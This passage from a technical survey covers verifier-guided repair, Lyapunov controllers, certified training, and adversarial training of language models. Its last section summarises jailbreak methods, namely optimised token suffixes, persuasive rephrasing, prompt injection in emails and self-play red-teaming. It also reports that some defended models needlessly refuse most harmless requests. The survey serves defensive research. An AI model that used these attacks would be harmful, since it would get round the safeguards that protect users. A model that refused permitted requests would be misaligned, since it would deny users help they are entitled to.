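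A falsifier can quickly find counterexamples with large violations. In a further experiment on the digit classifier, PGD ran until it found no more counterexamples, and only then did the verifier run. PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier that stopped at the first counterexample, and it sometimes found larger violations, so repair sped up considerably. However, the verifier often found counterexamples that PGD had missed, and the loop then needed several more rounds instead of ending with a proof on the verifier's first run.

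For a linear model, the engineer can skip the loop. The database index also contains straight-line models with one input, which estimate where a record is stored and must not be off by more than a set number of places. The worst error is always at one end of a model's range, so two constraints per property cover all inputs. Boetius and colleagues gave these constraints to a quadratic programming solver, which finds the best line directly:

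| Method | Repaired, error limit 100 | Repaired, error limit 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (loop) | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair (loop) | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |

The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists, so most likely no line could satisfy the stricter limit in the remaining 28% of cases, and SpecRepair missed another 14% that it could have repaired.

### Lyapunov functions for neural controllers

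Much of the work on training with counterexamples concerns controllers, because engineers have long known a kind of specification that suits them. Consider a motor that has to hold a pendulum upright. The state of the system is the pendulum's angle and speed. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. It must satisfy three conditions:

- V is zero when the pendulum is upright and at rest.
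- V is positive in every other state.
- V keeps falling as the pendulum moves under the controller.

If such a function V exists, the pendulum must settle at the upright position, as a ball that always rolls downhill ends at the bottom of a bowl. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the pendulum settles there. Engineers usually certify part of this region by choosing a level ρ and proving that every state with V below ρ leads to the upright position.

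The proof therefore only has to cover the next instant, not the whole future. Unlike the reachability proofs described earlier, a Lyapunov proof has no time limit. But the engineer has to find a V that meets the conditions at every state in the region. A counterexample is a state where V is not positive or does not fall. The controller may still work there, since a different V might fall along the same motion, so training can adjust either the controller or V.

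### From solvers to cheap attacks

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used a CEGIS loop to learn both together. Their learner adjusts a controller u and a network V by gradient descent to lower the average, over a set of sampled states, of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, rate of change of V at x) + V(0)².

Each term is positive only when one of the three conditions fails. dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, then searches for states that violate the conditions, and any it finds are added to the training set. Like counterexample-guided repair, the loop stores counterexamples and ends with a proof, but its training step minimises an average, as PGD training does.

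Chang and colleagues call the solver a falsifier, although by the usual definitions it is a verifier. The proof leaves out a tiny ball around the target, where V and its rate of change are both close to zero and rounding errors would cause trouble. The solver allows a small numerical error in its search, so its counterexamples may be slightly wrong, but this does no harm because each one is only an extra state to train on.

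The learner needs a good start, so Chang and colleagues set the controller to the solution of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that treats the system as linear near the target. V can start from random weights. They applied the method to landing a drone, steering a wheeled vehicle along a path and balancing a robot with several joints. According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), the certified regions were in some cases 600% larger than those that LQR guarantees. LQR is an easy baseline to beat, though, because its guarantee covers only the neighbourhood where the linear approximation is accurate.

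*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) points out that the controllers in that earlier work were linear and only V was a neural network. The 2021 paper uses neural networks for both and checks them with a mixed-integer program. The program requires a piecewise linear approximation of the system's motion, so it cannot handle general nonlinear systems directly. Both approaches also call a computationally demanding solver repeatedly during training.

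Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, took the solver out of the training loop. They look for violations with cheap gradient attacks while the networks train, and run α,β-CROWN only afterwards. They also changed the condition to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box, even at states outside the region that they would end up certifying. Yang and colleagues require that for every state x in the box B, with next state x′,

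either V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x′ is in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ,

where κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step. States with V at or above ρ no longer matter.

In a small example, the state is a point in a square from −1 to 1 in both directions, and each coordinate shrinks by a tenth at every step. V is the sum of the squared coordinates, so it falls by 19% per step, and no point ever leaves the square. Earlier methods would certify only the largest level set of V that fits inside the square, a circle with an area of 3.14. The new condition certifies the whole square, which has an area of 4.

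Yang and colleagues used this approach to certify controllers for a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor drone. These controllers receive only some measurements, and a second network estimates the rest of the state. The researchers believe nobody had certified neural controllers of this kind for general nonlinear systems before. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) also searches for counterexamples with PGD instead of a solver. It keeps the worst cases in a buffer and trains controllers and Lyapunov functions that depend on the system's parameters as well as its state.

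### What adversarial training adds for a pendulum

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) adds disturbances to the problem. In its main experiment, an unknown force of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque pushes on a simulated pendulum. Under a disturbance, V may rise, but only by as much as the disturbance accounts for.

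Junnarkar and colleagues train on random states and on states found by PGD. They store the PGD states in a buffer ranked by how bad the violations are. A state adds to the loss only while its margin is negative. When PGD has found no violation for a set number of consecutive epochs, they simulate the controller from states outside the current box and enlarge the box to cover the runs that reach the target. Training ends when the box stops growing.

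They then look for the largest level ρ that α,β-CROWN can certify. For each candidate level, they run PGD first, and run the verifier only if PGD finds no counterexample. If the proof fails, they try a lower level and certify a smaller region, instead of training further as in CEGIS.

The table gives the area of the certified region, in radians times radians per second, and the total computing time. In the "uncertain motor" experiment, the torque could be off by up to 25%.

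| Method | Area, disturbance | Minutes | Area, uncertain motor | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Same controller and V, checked with α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Trained V, same controller | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

Junnarkar and colleagues report a region up to 78 times as large as the baseline's. Most of that gain came from the verification method rather than from training. The baseline method replaces the pendulum's nonlinear motion with crude quadratic bounds. For the same controller and V, α,β-CROWN certified a region 51 times as large. Adversarial training then enlarged the region by a factor of 1.52, or 1.35 with the uncertain motor.

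Proving the result took much longer than training. In the disturbance experiment, training the controller and V took 6 of the 32 minutes, and with the uncertain motor it took 19 of 115. PGD found no violations in a region with an area of 13.1, slightly larger than the verified region's 12.5. In the strip between the two boundaries, the result is neither proved nor refuted. Before training, the two areas were about the same, so training had made the system a little harder to verify. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute this to the more complex V, for which the verifier's bounds are looser.

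Li and colleagues argue that training on counterexamples typically needs a specially chosen starting point, and that the trained network may be hard to verify even if it satisfies the specification. They prefer to train on the verifier's bounds, which made verification five times as fast in one quadrotor task.

### Repairing a controller from a failed proof

A collision may result from an action the controller took many steps earlier. If a car is already too close and too fast to stop, changing its last action before the crash won't help. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses a failed proof to find where the controller has to act differently.

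Their controllers divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. ReachECO works as follows:

1. Starting from the allowed initial states, compute boxes that contain every state the system could reach at each step.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, look for another action that would keep the system safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action there that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Repeat as necessary.
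4. Collect the safe alternatives for all the failures, and have a solver choose one action per cell that satisfies all of them, preferring actions close to the original ones.
5. Change the controller in those cells only, and resume the proof from the first step that the change affects.

This is a CEGIS loop that uses whole boxes of states instead of single counterexamples and replaces the training step with a choice from a finite list. Kresse and colleagues can therefore prove that it always ends, provided that the solver always finds a joint choice of actions when one exists. It may end without finding a repair. Any controller it returns is safe for the number of steps covered by the safety proof, or for all time if the reachable states stop spreading. The safety proof relies on bounds on the system's motion that Kresse and colleagues worked out separately for each task.

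Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with retraining on a cruise control task, in which a car must not hit a slower car ahead that drives at constant speed. Some methods need to know the losing set in advance, meaning the states from which the car can no longer avoid a collision. For two of these methods, the researchers built loops that verify the controller, retrain it on the failures together with safe examples of its old behaviour, and verify it again. The table gives averages over five controllers.

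| Method | Given the losing set | Certified | Seconds | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Retraining with the verifier BBReach | Yes | Yes | 25 | 96.9% |
| Retraining with the verifier NCubeV | Yes | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only alternative | No | Yes | 19 | 12.6% |
| Retraining with STLGym | No | No | 47 | 41.4% |

As expected, retraining changed far more of the behaviour, because it adjusts weights that affect the controller's actions everywhere. The changes may be tiny, however. With NCubeV, their average size was 0.036, the same as for ReachECO with the losing set. The NCubeV and STLGym rows are also for ordinary ReLU networks, which are harder to verify than controllers made of cells, so the times depend on more than the repair method. STLGym, which retrains on simulated drives without a verifier, produced no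 controller that avoided every collision, even in simulation.

Kresse and colleagues also repaired three controllers for spacecraft docking, a competition task on which no reachability tool had succeeded. They used their own cell-based controllers instead of the competition's network, so they did not solve the same problem. For the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

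The last test of ReachECO used a car that has to steer to a goal. The original controller made no unsafe move in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs had almost never entered. It is unknown whether the violation was a real corner case that 1,000 runs were too few to reveal or a false alarm caused by boxes that were too large. The repaired controller has a proof of safety either way.

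## Training on a verifier's bounds

A network that withstands every attack can still be very hard to verify. Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum controllers took several times as long to verify as to train, and nothing in their training made verification easier. Certified training makes networks easier to verify by replacing the attack in the training loop with a verifier's bound.

For any labelled image and any weights,

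loss at the attack's best find ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the verifier's bound.

PGD training lowers the loss on the highest-loss input the attack finds, whereas certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from the verifier's bounds.

### Interval bounds as a loss

Most certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP), the crudest kind of bound that verifiers compute. Gowal and others turned it into a practical training method. It describes the possible values at each layer by a list of centres c and a list of radii r. At the input, c is the image and every radius is ε. A linear layer that computes Wx + b turns these into

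c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. A ReLU layer turns the lower limit c − r into ReLU(c − r) and the upper limit c + r into ReLU(c + r). The new centre is halfway between these two values, and the new radius is half the distance between them.

At the output, this gives a lower limit mᵢ on the correct label's score minus the score of each wrong label i. The loss is then

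L_IBP = ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …),

which is the cross-entropy loss the network would have if every wrong label did as well as its limit allows, all at the same time. As Li and colleagues point out, bounds of this kind consist of ordinary arithmetic, so they have a gradient with respect to the weights and a training step can lower the loss directly.

If every mᵢ is positive, the network is proved robust on that training image. The proof doesn't apply to other images, so an engineer still has to run a verifier on the test set.

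Interval bounds on an untrained network are very loose, so training usually starts with the clean loss and a radius of zero, then gradually raises the radius to ε. Gowal and others minimise κ·(clean loss) + (1 − κ)·L_IBP and lower κ from 1 to 0 over the same period.

### The cost on the example network

The one-input example network fails around x = 0.8. If we treat its margin as the difference between two scores, a margin m gives a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)):

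| Source of the margin | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from x = 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| True worst input, x = 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| Interval bound for −1 to 1 | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The weight that causes the failure, w, starts at 3.4. The interval bound is 0.2 − 0.5w, so training on it lowers w from the first step. PGD training from x = 0 never changes w.

The bound becomes positive only when w falls below 0.4, although the specification already holds for any w below about 3.07. The repair in the previous section stopped at 2.6, where the interval bound is still −1.1. At w = 0.4, the dip in the graph has disappeared and the margin at x = 1 has risen from 0.7 to 2.2. If the training data required a margin near 0.7 there, the network would now fit them badly. Real training changes all the weights at once and could raise the constant instead, but it would have to add more than 1.5 to make the bound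 positive, when 0.1 would be enough to satisfy the specification.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Linear bounds are tighter, so in the example w has to fall much less. They prove the specification on the whole interval once w is below about 2.04. For image classifiers, however, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training methods based on tighter bounds consistently do worse than interval training.

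They cite two explanations. First, Jovanović and others found that tighter bounds can make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it hard to minimise. For example, a linear-bound method has to choose a line below every ReLU that may be on or off. One common rule chooses the line s if the upper limit of the input s is further from zero than the lower limit, and the flat line at zero otherwise. If s runs from −1 to just under 1, the rule chooses the flat line, so the lower bound on this ReLU is 0. If a training step then moves the upper limit to just over 1, the rule switches to the line s and the bound drops to −1. The same step would barely change an interval bound.

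The other explanation, from Mao and others, is that training on intervals produces weights for which interval bounds are tight. In the example, lowering w from 3.4 to 0.4 shrinks the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum from 1.4 to 0.2. A bound that is loose on an ordinary network can therefore be tight on a network trained with it. The drawback is that the trained network is much simpler, which is why later methods use the interval bound more sparingly.

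### SABR and MTL-IBP

SABR, by Müller and others, computes interval bounds on a small part of the allowed set. It runs PGD, then puts a box of radius τ·ε, with τ between 0 and 1, around the point where the attack stopped. If necessary, it shifts the box to keep it inside the allowed set. The loss is L_IBP for this box.

Suppose PGD on the example network stops at 0.8 and τ is 0.1. The box runs from 0.7 to 0.9, and its interval bound is 0.88 − 0.4w, which is positive once w falls below 2.2. Lowering w below 2.2 is far less damaging than lowering it below 0.4. But if PGD stops at −1, the box runs from −1 to −0.8 and w gets no gradient, as in PGD training.

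MTL-IBP, by De Palma and others, keeps the whole allowed set and mixes the two losses:

α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·(loss at PGD's best find).

With the losses in the table above, α ≈ 0.13 would give the true worst-case loss of 0.74. Nobody knows the true worst-case loss for a real network, so people have to find α by trial and error. Unlike SABR, MTL-IBP still lowers w when the attack misses the failure, because the interval term covers every allowed input.

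Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that a network is robust. That proof has to come from a verifier after training, and the mixtures produce networks that are harder to verify. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps. The network trained with plain IBP classified 57.50% of test images correctly under attack, and a fast linear-bound verifier certified 53.21%. The MTL-IBP network classified 68.76% correctly under attack, but the fast verifier certified only 50.09%. For the original MTL-IBP network, the published certified accuracy is 51.35% with the fast verifier and 63.24% with branch and bound, which is slower.

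Several later methods vary the mixture. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues propose, adds a teacher, a network of the same design that has already gone through PGD training. Its objective is

α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image).

The student learns to give the same probabilities under attack as the teacher gives without one. The attack is essential to this training. When the researchers trained a student only to match a teacher on clean images, its robust accuracy against changes of up to 8 steps was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%.

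In all these methods, the weight on the interval term can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried weights α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering α improved clean and robust accuracy throughout. Certified accuracy also improved at first, then collapsed.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT student with its PGD-trained teacher. Both are seven-layer convolutional networks, a standard size in this field but far smaller than the record-setting networks trained with PGD. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack and certified accuracy with α,β-CROWN.

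| Training | Largest change | Clean | Robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros for the PGD networks are rough estimates. The researchers ran the verifier on ten images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it verified none of them. Zero out of ten would not be surprising even if the verifier could handle a quarter of the test set.

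The share of images that the PGD network classifies correctly under every allowed change at 2/255 could thus be anything from almost zero to 72.41%. For the AD-CERT network, it is between 65.08% and 68.39%. If AutoAttack finds nearly all the failures, the PGD network is more robust, and an engineer who chooses the AD-CERT network for its proofs loses about nine points of clean accuracy and four of robust accuracy.

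At 8/255 the trade-off is much worse. Clean accuracy drops by about 20 points, and the certified network misclassifies nearly half of the clean images. This comparison may still understate the disadvantage of certified training, because the same paper lists another PGD network for this radius with 78.95% clean and 42.48% robust accuracy.

Changing the architecture has achieved more at this radius than changing the loss. SortNet, a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255, it does worse than the mixtures, with a certified accuracy of 56.94%.

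### Problems with comparing the methods

In certified training, each setting of α, τ or κ gives a different balance between clean and certified accuracy, and most papers report one setting that compares well with earlier work. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare methods on the whole curve of best trade-offs. They searched for that curve with 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark, adjusting the learning rate, training schedule and attack as well as the main trade-off setting.

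The next table compares some of their results with those from CTBench, an earlier benchmark for which Mao and others had already tuned the methods more carefully than in most of the original papers. CROWN-IBP is an older method that uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output during part of training.

| Method | Largest change | Clean, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Clean, retuned | Certified, retuned |
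|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
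| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At 2/255, SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP shrinks from 10.3 points to 3.8 in clean accuracy and from 6.5 points to 3.5 in certified accuracy, so much of the apparent progress came from poor settings for the older method. Kaulen and colleagues attribute part of this to researchers who had dropped the gradual shift from clean to certified loss. At 8/255, every method reaches a certified accuracy of around 35%, about what plain IBP had already achieved.

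They also object that researchers commonly use test images to choose settings. When they used a separate set of images instead, the results at 2/255 were always worse. They still used the test images for their main results, including those in the table, to stay comparable with earlier papers, so the retuned figures are also somewhat too high. Retraining with a different random seed can also change accuracy, so they disregard differences of less than half a point.

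By that standard, AD-CERT's lead is doubtful. Kaulen and colleagues did not test it, but its certified accuracy at 2/255 is only 0.54 points above that of their retuned MTL-IBP, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower. Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT beats CC-DIST, which also uses a teacher, by up to 5.40 points of certified accuracy in a controlled comparison. But they ran CC-DIST with the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and it reached 59.80%. CC-DIST's original paper reports 64.60%, which would reduce the difference to about half a point. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

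A fair comparison takes a lot of computing time. Verifying the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the trade-off curve unchanged, so an engineer choosing between settings can start with a short time limit.

### A quadrotor controller that is faster to verify

Image classifiers need proofs only for small sets around particular photographs. A Lyapunov proof for a controller has to cover a whole region of states, and a single bound on such a region would be uselessly loose. Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, therefore split the region during training. Their method, CT-BaB, works as follows:

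1. Divide the region into a coarse grid of boxes, which serve as the training examples.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each box, and run PGD there too.
3. Take a training step on the controller and the Lyapunov function together.
4. After each pass through the boxes, cut every unproved box in two, along whichever dimension lowers the loss most.

With s as a small slack, the loss is

average over boxes of [max(0, s − bound) + λ·max(0, s − PGD's lowest margin)] + a term that favours a large region of attraction.

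Without the last term, training could satisfy the specification by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing. CT-BaB uses linear bounds, which have performed poorly on images. They work well here, perhaps because the inputs have few dimensions and the boxes keep getting smaller.

Splitting would help on the example network even with interval bounds. If we cut the interval at 0.5, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, the interval bound is positive on all five pieces at w = 2.6. Training could stop at that weight instead of forcing w below 0.4.

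The fivefold speed-up in verification that Li and colleagues report in their May 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN is for a two-dimensional quadrotor, compared with a model trained with CEGIS. They give no conditions, but the figure matches results in the first version of the CT-BaB paper, from November 2024. The quadrotor is a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, and its controller receives the full state. α,β-CROWN took 1.1 hours to verify the controller that Yang and colleagues had trained on PGD counterexamples and 11.5 minutes to verify the CT-BaB controller, which is 5.7 times as fast. The CT-BaB controller's certified region was also 16 times as large.

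A later version of the paper, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, reports larger gains:

| Controller's input | Verification, CEGIS | Verification, CT-BaB | Growth of certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Some measurements only | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

These times depend on more than how easy each network is to verify, because in the later version α,β-CROWN starts from the boxes that training has already cut and so skips part of the search. Training with CT-BaB also takes longer. With full state input, training and verification together took 1.51 hours, compared with 1.24 for the CEGIS controller, so an engineer who needs only one proof of this controller would get a larger certified region but save no time. She would save time if she had to verify the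 same controller repeatedly. With partial measurements, she would save time even on a single proof if CT-BaB training took less than about eight hours longer than CEGIS training.

The comparison covers one simulated vehicle and one CEGIS method. Some researchers worked on both methods and on α,β-CROWN. The CEGIS method also ran the verifier only after training, so the result provides little evidence about loops that call a verifier in every round.

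Other researchers train on bounds that extend over several time steps. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) compute a set that contains every state a robot could reach, and add a penalty for large sets to the ordinary training loss. They start with short horizons and small disturbances and gradually increase both, because the sets would otherwise grow too fast early in training to give a useful gradient.

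## Adversarial training of language models

A chatbot can fail by giving dangerous instructions, lying, or obeying a command hidden in an email that its user asked it to summarise. People can recognise these failures, but engineers searching for them have no exact margin to compute and cannot change a prompt by a tiny amount.

### Searching text and judging answers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly to fool an image model, but has to swap whole tokens to fool a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt. The attacker can still use the gradient to find swaps that might help, but it usually points to an embedding that doesn't match any token, so the attack has to try real tokens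 one after another. Other attacks use a second language model to rephrase the request until the target model complies.

The margin usually comes from a judge, a model that classifies the answer as harmful or safe. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 100, a search that tries 1,000 prompts on a perfectly safe model will report about ten failures. If the judge fails to flag some kind of harmful answer, training will not discourage that kind and may even reward it. Deception is even harder to judge, because a lie may look exactly like an honest mistake.

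There is also no agreed formal specification of a harmful answer. A nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a lethal dose. In practice, researchers use lists of harmful requests, such as the benchmark HarmBench, and count any answer that complies as a failure. A model that refuses everything would pass such a test, so researchers also measure how often a model answers harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous.

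### Training on prompts found by people and programs

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes a 2022 project in which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to train a classifier that would almost never miss an injury in a story. A language model continued short stories, and the classifier had to reject every continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, some with a tool that suggested changes to the text, and the researchers trained the classifier on the examples the contractors found.

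Training doubled the time a contractor needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary stories did not suffer. But a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in less than half an hour, even though the task was much narrower than avoiding harm in general, so the classifier was far less reliable than the project had aimed for.

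Automated attackers can produce many more prompts. The usual training objective, which *MixAT* (2025) sets out, is to minimise

average over harmful requests of [ln p(harmful answer | x̂) − ln p(safe answer | x̂)] − average over ordinary requests of ln p(good answer | x).

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and x̂ is the altered request that makes the harmful answer most likely. The last term is meant to keep the model useful. The first term can fall without limit. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, and so does cutting it from 0.01% to 0.0001%, although the second cut hardly matters in practice. Some researchers therefore stop counting improvements beyond a threshold, so that training doesn't damage the model to achieve them.

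Finding x̂ takes most of the computation. R2D2, an early method of this kind, keeps a pool of attack prompts and refreshes it during training. For a model with 7 billion weights, R2D2 needed the equivalent of 128 hours on a single GPU.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over tokens. It replaces x̂ with the embeddings of the original request plus a small change δ, and uses PGD to find the δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The change to each token's embedding can be no larger than ε. The model therefore trains on embeddings that usually don't correspond to any text a user could type.

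Latent adversarial training makes the change further inside the network, to the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. With h for the activations at the chosen layer, the version in He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, minimises

loss on the clean input + λ · max over h′ near h of the loss when h′ replaces h.

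He and colleagues compared these methods on a film review classifier built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Before training, an attack that adds optimised tokens to the end of a review changed the classification 97% of the time.

| Training | Attack success | Accuracy on clean reviews | Operations per training step (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | – |
| R2D2 (real tokens) | 58% | 100% | 3,750 |
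| Continuous (embeddings) | 8% | 98% | 185 |
| Latent (activations) | 2% | 95% | 167 |

Latent training used less than a twentieth of R2D2's computation per step and left far fewer failures, though R2D2 might have improved with more rounds. These results may not carry over to a chatbot, because the classifier here has only two possible answers and a clear specification.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) partly explains why training on inputs that no text can produce should protect a model against real text. It studies a much simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, and proves an upper bound on its error under attacks on the input. The bound falls as the ε used in training on embeddings grows. Fu and Wang consider this a clear explanation, but a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee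 a lower error, and a chatbot's task is much more complex than linear regression.

Fu and Wang's experiments on six chat models show that this training can make models harder to attack but worse at answering ordinary requests. Each model trained in about 16 minutes or less. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of the optimised-token attack fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. But when another model compared Mistral's answers to ordinary requests with an older model's answers, Mistral's won 91% of the time before training and only 16% afterwards. Adding a term that evens out the scale of the embeddings raised this to 29% with almost the same robustness. On Llama 3.1, the same term lowered the win rate from 46% to 30%.

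### The rise in needless refusals

*MixAT* combines the two approaches. It first rephrases a harmful request persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording, so that PGD starts from a prompt that is already dangerous. The paper tests the method on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds. It also uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests worded to provoke refusals, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

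The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. The GPU-hours are the training time multiplied by the number of H200 processors.

| Training | Requests broken | Harmless requests answered | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.2% | – |
| Rephrased requests only | 85.0% | 71.6% | 5 |
| Continuous | 92.5% | 52.4% | 11.3 |
| Latent | 75.0% | 78.8% | 2.3 |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% | 6 |
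| MixAT with optimised tokens | 5.0% | 46.8% | 48.5 |

MixAT was far more robust than the methods it combines, and adding searches over real tokens increased its robustness further but took eight times the computation. However, the MixAT model refused about 60% of the harmless requests. This problem hardly showed in its score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell only from 77.7% to 75.6%, but its score for conversation fell from 85.3 to 62.3. The paper says MixAT has a better trade-off than earlier methods, which is true for robustness but not for needless refusals.

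With only 40 requests, the figures are also imprecise. If a model breaks on six of 40 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 29%. Retraining can also change the results. A published Llama 3 model with latent training broke on 40% of requests, but the one the researchers trained themselves with the public code broke on 67.5%.

They also tested whether the attack needs to adapt as the model changes during training. When they generated all the rephrased requests in advance against the original Llama 3, the share of broken requests rose from 25% to 52.5%.

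Another way to get more from each attack is to give the hardest prompts more weight. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average adversarial loss with

t · ln(average of e^(loss/t)),

where t controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest losses (they adjust t during training and add a term that limits the shift). Suppose that 99 prompts have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. In an ordinary average, the hard prompt has 1% of the influence on the next training step. With t = 1, it has 36%.

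Adding this to one continuous method reduced average attack success on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%, and reduced the share of simple harmless questions answered from 97.5% to 95%. On Llama 3, one variant reduced attack success from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues call this the main exception, yet their results for Zephyr-7B include a larger drop in harmless questions answered, from 97.5% to 47.5%. They also point out that putting more weight on known attacks doesn't protect a model against very different attacks.

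### Self-play between attacker and defender

An attacker trained against a fixed model tends to find one trick and repeat it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that 86% of the prompts from such an attacker used the same tactic. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains the attacker and defender together, and no tactic made up more than 30% of its prompts.

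One language model plays both roles. As attacker, it receives a request and disguises it. As defender, it answers the disguised request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge then scores the exchange. In its basic form the game is

minimise over the attacker the maximum over the defender of the average of r(prompt, answer),

where r is negative for a harmful answer, zero for a refusal and positive for an answer that is both safe and helpful. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The argument is short. The defender could always refuse and score zero, so at equilibrium its average can't be below zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would send only that prompt and push the average below zero.

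The theorem depends on the judge, because "safe" means r isn't negative. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues proved that even a simple adversarial game can cycle forever. The practical version also changes the rewards. Half the attacker's starting requests are harmless, and the attacker wins if it makes the defender refuse one of them. Without this rule, the defender could win by refusing everything.

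| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B before | After | Llama 3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests answered | 74.2% | 37.2% | 67.5% | 21.4% |
| XSTest harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 96.3% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Win rate against GPT-4o | 36.9% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 21.4% |

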